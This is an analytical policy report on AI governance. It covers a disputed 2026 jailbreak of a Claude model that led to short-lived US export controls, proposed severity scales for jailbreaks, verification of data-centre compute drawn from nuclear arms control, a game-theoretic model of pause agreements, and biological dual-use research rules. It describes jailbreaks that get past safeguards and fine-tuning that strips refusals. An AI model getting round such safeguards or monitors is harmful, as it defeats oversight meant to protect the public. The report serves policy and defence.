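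The accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, cites public reports that the jailbreak unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic described the flaws it saw in a demonstration as minor and already known. It said that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the flaws in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has published no evidence against the results.

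On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI agreed that its old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong.

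Mondaq describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Reddie points out that these controls regulate transfers across borders, whereas the weights had stayed in the United States and foreigners had only sent requests to them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set by statute. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases by leading developers would essentially halt.

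The two sides had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak is too severe. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have given officials something to dispute in public, although companies that sell models are writing it.

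### What the law requires

Current laws require developers to assess their models but let them choose most of the tests and thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues note that it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for missing a shared minimum, so vague thresholds are legally safer than precise ones. The law counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations that bring a model within its scope, but it has no separate test for what others might add to published weights.

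New York's RAISE Act, which uses similar limits for catastrophic harm, takes effect on 1 January 2027. NIST's federal guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, reached a second draft in January 2025. It is voluntary and does not require testing.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic covers the code and the Californian law in a compliance framework separate from its better-known policy, so the thresholds in that policy may not be the ones it is legally accountable for.

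Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify someone else's model generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models took roughly 1/1,500 of the original computation, so an attacker could do about 500 times as much before reaching the limit. The original developer therefore has to anticipate such changes. Under the code of practice, developers should try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as realistic misusers would, which can include fine-tuning the model.

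## Do the ideas used for nuclear and industrial facilities apply to AI?

California and the European Union can demand reports from a developer and penalise it for breaking the rules. Governments that want to limit each other's AI have no such power, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying with their agreement. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

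### Warning time at a nuclear plant

Nuclear latency is the capacity a country gains from its civilian nuclear industry to build a nuclear weapon. A country with reactors, engineers and an enrichment plant has some latency whatever its intentions. In 1968, the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb, according to *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's study of how technology affects arms control.

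The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of the same year allows latency. Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but they may still produce material that could be used in one, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can verify that the use is peaceful. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there to see whether any is missing. They aim to detect a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon.

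Breakout time, the time from a decision to break the limit to possession of the weapon, shows how long they have:

breakout time = (amount needed − stock) ÷ rate of production + conversion time

Suppose a weapon needs 100 units of material and conversion takes 2 months. If the stock already holds 100 units, only the 2 months of conversion remain.

| Stock (units) | Production (units a month) | Months to produce the rest | Breakout time (months) |
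|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 70 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Now suppose that inspectors visit every six months and that the country breaks its promise the day after a visit. If it started with 20 units, the inspectors find out with four months left for other governments to respond. If it started with 70, it has the weapon a month before they return. The plant is the same in both cases, but the larger stock leaves no time for a warning. Inspectors can compensate by visiting more often. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, that breakout time affects how often nuclear inspections have to take place.

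The formula covers only plants that inspectors know about, and it assumes that inspectors recognise a diversion when they see one. It cannot show whether anyone would act on the warning.

### Silos and fermenters

States don't accept inspections equally readily for every technology. Vaynman and Volpe explain part of the difference with two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, come from different production lines and operate in different places, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how many uses a technology has in the armed forces and the economy, which depends partly on how cheap it is to adopt. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see secrets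 unrelated to the agreement.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a missile freeze, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive equipment. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Long-range rockets also had few uses, so monitoring them revealed little else.

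A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes or cells under controlled conditions, can be used to make vaccines and enzymes or to grow a dangerous organism. An outside observer cannot tell which. Biotechnology is also part of many industries, so an inspector who looked closely enough to find out might learn trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in what they call the "dead zone", where states need close inspection but cannot tolerate it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance.

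Nuclear plants fall between these cases. Civilian and military production look much the same, but nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against the nuclear industry, but they did not mention risks to the rest of the country's defences. They also thought inspections would help by showing Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

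Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and judged that 23 of the 29 resulting cases strongly supported their theory. They rated the cases themselves, and one pair is hard for the theory to explain. Modern chemical and biological technology get the same ratings, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and little to distinguish the two. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret biological weapons were unlikely to threaten them seriously. The two dimensions help work out what inspectors would need and what they might expose, but they aren't enough to predict whether states will agree.

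### Where data centres and model weights belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. They think that military and civilian systems will look alike, that telling them apart will require access to their inner workings, and that states will refuse this access because the same technology will be used throughout their armies and industries. This prediction comes from their theory. Their 29 cases cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leave out components and means of production, the categories that include most AI hardware.

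The prediction also does not distinguish between data centres and model weights, although they pose quite different problems for an inspector. The last two rows of this table apply the two dimensions to each. For AI, an inspector has to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, and both may be civilian.

| Object | Telling permitted from forbidden use | Range of uses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
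| Missile in a silo | Easy from a distance | Narrow | Limits with little or no inspection |
| Nuclear plant | Needs inspection | Narrow | Limits with intrusive inspection |
| Fermenter | Needs close inspection | Wide in industry | A ban without verification |
| Data centre for training large models | Needs access to the computing | Narrow if it does nothing else | Inspection may be possible |
| Model weights | Needs tests of each copy | Very wide | Little that inspectors can do |

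A large data centre is easy to see, but outsiders usually can't tell what it is being used for without inspecting it. An American official made the same point about nuclear plants in 1967, saying that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". A data centre's operator can also switch from permitted to forbidden work by starting a different program, which is much faster than any conversion in the nuclear industry.

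Data centres differ in how closely they are integrated with other activities. A commercial cloud centre may hold the records of banks, hospitals and ministries, all of which would object to a foreign inspector. A centre that only trains large models is more isolated and very expensive, like a nuclear plant. Governments can influence how integrated a centre is by deciding where companies may build. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections would expose less.

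A model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests can have weights of the same size and format as the original's, so an inspector would have to compare or test the copies to find the difference. The fine-tuning can take only hours. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and a law firm, a school and an army may all use the same ones. The weights of open-weight models are public, but what each user does with a copy is hidden.

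### A large training run

As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published compute estimate had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 1.2 exaFLOP an hour, the working speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for an H100 processor, this comes to about 420 million processor-hours, or some 174,000 processors running for 100 days. If each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw about 240 megawatts. A government would struggle to hide buying that many chips, constructing the buildings and supplying the power. Harack and colleagues think that states can already learn roughly what others are investing in computing and power without their cooperation.

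The breakout formula also applies to AI, with some adjustment. The amount needed is the computation for the forbidden model, the rate depends on the number of processors, and conversion is the fine-tuning and testing afterwards. The equivalent of stored uranium is a partly trained model, since computation itself can't be stored. In the example, a country starting from nothing needs 100 days of training before conversion, while one with a permitted model that has already had four-fifths of the training needs only 20. An agreement that lets countries train models up to a limit therefore also lets them complete part of the training for a forbidden model in advance.

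The analogy also weakens in other ways. A given bomb design needs the same amount of uranium every year, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Developers can also divide a training run among several data centres, so inspectors could not rely on finding one large site. Harack and colleagues assume that both problems will be serious, because they want proposals that would work even in bad conditions. They also warn that the best graphics processors for home computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement that ignored these processors might leave much computing power outside its limits.

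### Checking what the processors did

The harder task is to find out which computations a cluster ran. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules about computing in data centres today, but that it looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. Both sides inspect the data centre's hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can alter it or route work around it.
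2. As the hardware runs a job, it produces cryptographic commitments to the code and data. A commitment is a short string that does not reveal the material but can later prove that a file is the one the hardware used.
3. The operator supplies the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. Matching them against the commitments shows whether the operator has supplied the real material.
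4. The neutral centre runs the other side's tests on the material and releases only the results.

Some leading chips already have security features, known as confidential computing, that could produce the commitments. Alternatively, new devices installed in the network could record commitments for all the traffic passing through. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the AI chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, since they do not need the most advanced manufacturing. Adding new functions to the chips themselves would take years. The other side would also be hard to reassure about these functions, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

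To support rules about training, a developer could submit a training plan in advance that lists the data, algorithms and settings. A verifier could then use a record of the actual training to confirm that the plan had produced the model. With enough data and computation, the verifier could even repeat parts of the run, although exact repetition is difficult on current hardware because small random differences build up.

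The scheme is more convincing for checking what a cluster ran than for deciding whether the work was dangerous. A perfect record of a model's training in virology does not show whether the developer wants a vaccine or a weapon, and the tests in the neutral centre would have the same weaknesses as any other test of a model. Rival governments employ many of the world's best hackers, and they would all have to trust the centre's security against them.

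Inspectors would still need to know about undeclared work. A country can show that it has a training cluster much more easily than it can show that it has no others. Because the supply of chips is limited, however, accounting for them helps, as it does for uranium. If a country has 100,000 processors and its records account for 99 per cent of a year's running time, the remaining 1 per cent is 8.8 million processor-hours. That is about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest training run. The country might own undeclared chips, but it could not easily hide a frontier training run on the declared ones.

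### Adapting a finished model

The same unexplained 1 per cent would be enough for more than 400,000 repetitions of the longest recovery run in the protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues. That run used about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the largest training run used about 21 million times as much. The recovery run amounts to 20 hours of work for one processor, which satellites and electricity meters will not detect.

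The figure of 21 million exaggerates the difference between adapting a model and training it, because the two runs involved models of very different sizes. The protein model had only 3 billion parameters, and its original training took about 240 times as much computation as the recovery. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in model size, and restoring a missing ability to a frontier model would take more computation. The comparison also leaves out data, skill, failed attempts and any later laboratory work, and the recovery restored performance on protein tests, not an ability to make a weapon.

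Even with a large allowance for all this, adaptation takes little compute compared with frontier training. OpenAI assumed an attacker adapting gpt-oss would have a computing budget of at least $1 million. At $2 per processor-hour, that buys 500,000 processor-hours, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the compute used in the largest training run. An inspector looking for frontier training could easily miss a run of that size. At the low end, Harack and colleagues estimate that small changes to a large open model cost thousands of dollars and can be made on consumer hardware. They describe such work as much harder to govern than large training runs.

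Material accounting fails for a more basic reason, which is that copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. An inspector can detect stolen uranium because the store contains less of it, but counting the models in a data centre would not reveal a theft. The copy works as well as the original, and neither running nor fine-tuning it uses it up, so one theft can supply any number of users.

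In the breakout formula, a person who has downloaded a capable open-weight model already has the full amount needed, so only the conversion time remains, and that may be a day. Monthly inspections would be useless, and daily ones would have to cover every computer that might run the model. Guarding the weights of closed models still gives some protection, though that protection may last only months if open-weight developers catch up.

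This is one reason to put limits early in the process, on chips and large training runs, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Once a capable model is public, governments have to concentrate on what people do with it. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession for technologies in the dead zone. But governments can then respond only after someone has done damage. They are in a somewhat better position with biological and chemical work, because a plan still needs materials and equipment that suppliers and inspectors may notice. Suppliers and inspectors have no comparable opportunity to notice plans for an attack on a computer network.

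### Better monitoring, better spying

In August 2026 Daley argued that better monitoring of AI can also mean better spying. Arms control has long had this problem. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could disclose information and so create "an unacceptable risk" to the United States. By then American satellites did so many jobs that a Soviet inspector looking for weapons could have learned about much else.

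Inspectors can see even more at a data centre. A complete list of a country's AI chips and their locations would help an inspector confirm that none was missing, but it would also help an enemy choose targets. Access to training data or algorithms could give a competitor years of research. A monitoring device in the network might itself contain a hidden channel for sending out secrets.

The neutral data centre is meant to avoid this by releasing an answer without the material behind it. Harack and colleagues also want researchers to study data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location. If such methods worked, Daley's point would apply mainly to human inspectors and to general access. But governments would have to trust that a device built partly by a rival reveals only what the agreement allows, and the most secretive agencies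 would be the hardest to persuade. For this reason, Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain very difficult to verify.

Powers to intervene would be even more sensitive. A system that could shut down a dangerous model in an emergency could also let a country shut down a rival's computers at the start of a war. If every country could veto its use, the system might never operate.

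### When computing grows during a pause

In the nuclear example, the warning time shrank because the stock grew. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a case in which the stock stays the same and the rate rises. Two countries agree to stop improving their most advanced AI but keep adding processors. If one later cheats, it has more computing power than it would have had at the start, so it needs less time to overtake the other.

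The paper, by an economist at Texas A&M University, is a theoretical model. In its main example:

- The follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.
- Installed computing doubles every six months. Because extra computing brings diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year.
- The pause is to last 36 months. Both countries continue safety research.
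- Monitoring never produces a false alarm, and a country that learns of cheating can restart its own programme immediately.
- A follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader gains a decisive advantage.
- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, based the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time on judgement, not measurement. The follower takes longer than six months to catch up because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the follower then has to rely on its own slower research.

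Gan gives each country a score for every outcome. If both comply, each gets 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so it would rather restart than wait. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month and lowers each country's score by 27 × m.

If a country has w months to discover the other's cheating, the chance of doing so in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). A cheat whom the other side catches in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. One who escapes gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay as long as:

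2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) + 3.2 × e^(−m × w)

This gives m × w ≥ 0.383, so a shorter response time requires more monitoring. But neither country will give up more points for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Under both limits, a country must have at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
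|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed. After that, the agreement is not worthwhile for either side.

Month 18.9 comes from an illustrative example and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Halving that cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, close to the end of the period the model can handle, while doubling it prevents the countries from ever reaching an agreement. Cooperation ends in month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing doubles every three months instead of six. It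 can end as early as month 12.4 if the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader also shrinks as computing grows.

Whether the agreement holds also depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. The main example puts this risk at 40 per cent, but Gan's separate simulation of the same scenario puts it at 80 per cent. With the simulated risks, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version with a 28 per cent risk, the countries gain less from avoiding a race, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

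The model also uses a weaker standard than nuclear inspectors do, because it treats monitoring as sufficient if countries would not gain on average by cheating. With just enough monitoring to meet that standard, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that lowers each country's payoff by about 5.2 points, more than three times what the country gains from cooperating. That figure includes only the resources used for monitoring, so the risk of spying would add to it.

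The model's general result is more persuasive than its dates. If an agreement freezes models but lets research capacity grow, the time available to respond will shrink, whatever the model's other values are. In the model, the shrinking stops if the follower's research capacity stops growing, which suggests that a long pause would need a limit on chips as well as on training. The nuclear counterpart is a limit on how fast a plant can enrich uranium. Gan also finds that an agreement lasts longer if it commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, because this makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. In the main example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. By comparison, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, would have them pause for five years.

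## Do the rules for dual-use biological research apply to AI?

The rules for dual-use biological research look like a closer model for AI than nuclear inspections do, because biologists have had to worry about dangerous knowledge as well as dangerous material. Nuclear inspectors mostly count material, which does not help much with something people can copy, such as an AI model. The biological rules cover dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

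### From seven experiments to a federal policy

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven classes of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them. They were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
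- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted scientists to do most of the policing themselves, through existing university committees. The government set up a national advisory board but did not require anyone to review such experiments. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, calls the 2004 report excellent but neglected.

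In 2011, a Dutch team and an American team submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* describing how they had altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. In December, the US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. Opponents replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had a workable way to give the full papers only to the people who needed them. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

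The US government issued its first DURC policy in the same month as the board's reversal. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, preserves the definition, which covers research "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could "directly" misapply. These two qualifiers narrow the definition, because almost any biological research could eventually contribute to harm indirectly. The policy applied to only 15 agents and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities their own duties from September 2015, and a 2017 framework dealt separately with pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

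### From listed agents to foreseeable outcomes

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules into one policy. According to the University of California's staff guide *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, a project met the policy's main test if it involved a listed agent or toxin and if one of several results, such as greater transmissibility, was reasonably foreseeable. A second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy vastly expanded the number of agents and experiments that needed review and put substantial new burdens on institutions.

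The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an order the day before to revise or replace it. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for suspending federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. It gave officials 120 days to write the new policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that they had missed the deadline. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

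*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the three earlier ones. It drops the list of agents and covers research on any biological agent if the work could lead to both one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Five of the outcomes closely match classes on the 2004 list. The other two are making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent.

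The new policy also puts stricter limits on risky work. Under the 2024 rules, scientists could often do such work with safeguards. The government now refuses to fund research that seeks one of the outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing it. It also refuses to fund life-science research in countries it considers a concern. Less certain cases, in which experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", go to review.

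### How a review works

1. The lead scientist compares the proposal with the seven outcomes and signs a statement on whether it might produce any of them.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution, with at least five qualified members, weigh the risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If a funding agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan may change the experiment, restrict entry to the laboratory, tighten computer security or require the scientist to warn a journal before submitting a paper.
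4. A single national board examines the file, ideally within 90 days, and advises the agency on whether to fund the project.
5. The agency makes the plan a condition of the money, and the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year.
6. If the work may turn out to be of the prohibited kind after all, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider a stricter review for papers on dual-use research, but does not let the board veto them.

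The policy set deadlines for building this system: 18 October 2026 for the national board, 17 November for the funding agencies' guidance (though another passage gives them until January), and mid-January 2027 for the institutions' committees. Meanwhile, NIH, the main American funder of medical research, is keeping suspect projects paused until it has set its own requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

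### Work that stays on a computer

The 2024 federal policy left computer models and simulations to voluntary guidance, but some institutions chose to oversee such work anyway. The Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the biomedical research institute's set of rules, covers purely computational projects.

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist may use federal money to build a biological model, or even to design a new biological agent on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration assigned a group of officials to monitor developments rather than prohibiting funding for biological research that uses AI.

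Applying the rules only to physical work is reasonable as long as that work remains difficult, as it was for the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, and somebody checks it. Purchases of synthetic DNA are the obvious place to check. The 2025 order directed officials to revise the federal framework for screening these purchases within 90 days, and to plan for screening buyers who have no federal funding. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory.

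The line is harder to defend when the design itself is the hazard. The policy lists an "information hazard" among the serious consequences that reviewers should consider. A federally funded scientist who designed a dangerous agent and published the design would not have made the agent, but someone in a laboratory without federal money could try to make it.

### Carrying the parts over to AI

Each part of DURC review has a rough counterpart in AI.

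| In biology | In AI | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment | Training or releasing a model | A decision that others can examine before it is final |
| A listed agent | A listed capability | A trigger that everyone can read in advance |
| A foreseeable result | A test result | Evidence of danger before the damage |
| A committee or national board | A company's safety board or an outside evaluator | Scrutiny by people who are not doing the work |
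| A withheld paper | Withheld weights | Control over who gets the dangerous part |

Once an experiment ends, a committee can compare what happened with what the scientist proposed, but a model may gain abilities for years after release. The developer of a hosted model could follow something like the 24-hour rule, while the developer of an open-weight model could only report the problem.

Lists also work better for biological agents than for AI capabilities, because a laboratory either has a listed virus or does not, while a model can have a capability to some degree. A list of capabilities therefore needs a threshold for each entry, and the vague wording of developers' own thresholds shows how hard it is to agree on one.

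The best time to review a general-purpose AI model is probably after training and before release, which is later than in biology. Biology reviewers must predict the outcome of an experiment, because doing it could create the danger. Prediction is less reliable for AI. A committee that had read only the training plan for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, might not have expected its skill at hacking. But testers can examine a finished model on harmless stand-in tasks, and the results are in some ways better evidence than biology reviewers have.

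A university committee may be too lenient with colleagues at the same university. The national board checks the committee's work, since board members must have no conflicts of interest and the board advises the agency that funds the research. A company's safety board advises the company itself. Outside evaluators are more independent, and some have had good access. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it calls the first review of its kind. SecureBio's access was similar to the national board's access to a full project file, but SecureBio has no grant to withhold if it objects to the findings.

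AI developers can let people use a hosted model without releasing its weights, an option journals lack because nobody can use a scientific paper without reading it. However, developers can't remove a few dangerous facts from a trained model's weights as cleanly as an editor can cut a few paragraphs from a paper. In both fields, withholding mainly delays access, because other laboratories may repeat an experiment and open-weight developers may catch up.

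### A project has a purpose, a model has users

Review of dual-use research of concern (DURC) begins with a named scientist who has a stated aim. Reviewers can ask whether the work is worth doing, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question and whether this team can do it safely. They also know whom to hold responsible. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot answer such questions, because customers will choose how to use the model after its release, and most of their millions of uses will be unrelated to biology. A committee could still weigh the risks and benefits of the model as a whole, but it would have to account for uses that nobody has yet thought of.

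The rules also depend on scientists being honest. They guard against accidents and against strangers who might misuse a published result, but not against a person planning an attack, who does not apply for a grant or sign a statement about the seven outcomes. The main worry with AI is that such a person will use it.

Existing review covers part of the problem. If a federally funded scientist used a chatbot to plan a prohibited experiment, the experiment would still be prohibited, and reviewers would not need to know about the chatbot. Reviewers would miss people working outside the review system, as they did before chatbots existed, but those people may now be able to do more.

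Developers that run access programmes for vetted users, such as Anthropic's for life scientists, can ask applicants roughly what a university committee would ask. They could also accept the committee's approval of a project as evidence of its purpose. Such checks would assess the user rather than the model, and would work only while the developer controls access.

### Specialised biological models

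A model trained on DNA or proteins is much more like a research project than a general-purpose model is. It has a narrow purpose, a known set of training data and mostly scientific users, and its developers often work at universities on public grants. Before training starts, a funder could ask for a plan that lists the data the team will leave out, the abilities it expects, the tests it will run and the people who will receive the weights. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open chose on their own to exclude viral data. Reviewers could have asked them to test, before publishing the weights, how easily someone could put the data back.

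American rules do not require any of this. The 2026 policy defines life-science research to include genomics and bioinformatics, so building a DNA model counts. But the policy's prohibition covers research "with a biological agent" and exempts purely computational work.

A single country's funders would also reach only some developers. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of the 57 leading tools the survey examined, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Developers do not seem to be holding back the riskier tools, so reviewers would add a check on their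 release.

General-purpose models are making the distinction less clear. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude, working on its own, designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) and that laboratory experiments validated them. Agents that can run specialised software also let people use it who could not have done so before. A committee that approved a protein model on the assumption that only experts could operate it might have to reconsider its decision a year later.

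### Listing capabilities and grading data

Chan and colleagues argue that developers and policymakers lack clear, consistently applied boundaries for the most dangerous biological capabilities. They want evaluators to concentrate on abilities linked to large-scale harm. They write that a highly dangerous agent would probably need traits beyond a new sequence, such as efficient replication, easy transmission, immune evasion, a wider host range or resistance to treatment. Biologists have been reviewing much the same properties since 2004. A list of AI capabilities could borrow them, and reviewers could draw on two decades of debate about what each one means.

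Applying such a list would still take judgement. Chan and colleagues describe a protein model that researchers adjusted to produce more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu. Greater stability of an agent is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. But a more stable surface protein is not a hardier virus, and it is useful in a vaccine because it keeps its shape. A simple rule against models that improve the stability of viral proteins would have stopped this work.

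Some biosecurity researchers want to control the data used to train models, since computing power and skill are weaker barriers. They would sort pathogen data into tiers by how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and restrict the higher tiers more tightly. The idea works best for data that laboratories have not yet produced, since nobody can withdraw what is already in public databases.

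Supporters of open science have good objections to restricting data. Open data lets scientists check one another's results and combine findings from many laboratories, and even the 2024 policy called open communication of federally funded research "vital". Small laboratories, and those in countries the gatekeepers distrust, may wait longest for permission. Maiwald and colleagues also found that related data can partly restore a model's missing ability, so restrictions may achieve less than planned. The argument for restriction is strongest for a small class of new measurements showing how changes to a dangerous pathogen affect its behaviour, because few people need them and nobody can download them yet.

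### Publishing in tiers

Researchers have already tried graded access on a small scale. In October 2025 *Science* published a study, led by Microsoft researchers, of whether AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the most sensitive data and code. Applicants must give their identity, employer and purpose, and specialists decide whether to approve them. The material is sorted into several tiers by hazard, and recipients sign an agreement on how they may use and share it. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer sensitive and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

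The influenza dispute had no gatekeeper like IBBIS. In 2012 the choice in practice was to publish everything or leave out details that health officials said they needed. With IBBIS, the journal could publish the conclusions for everyone while developers of screening software got what they needed to improve it.

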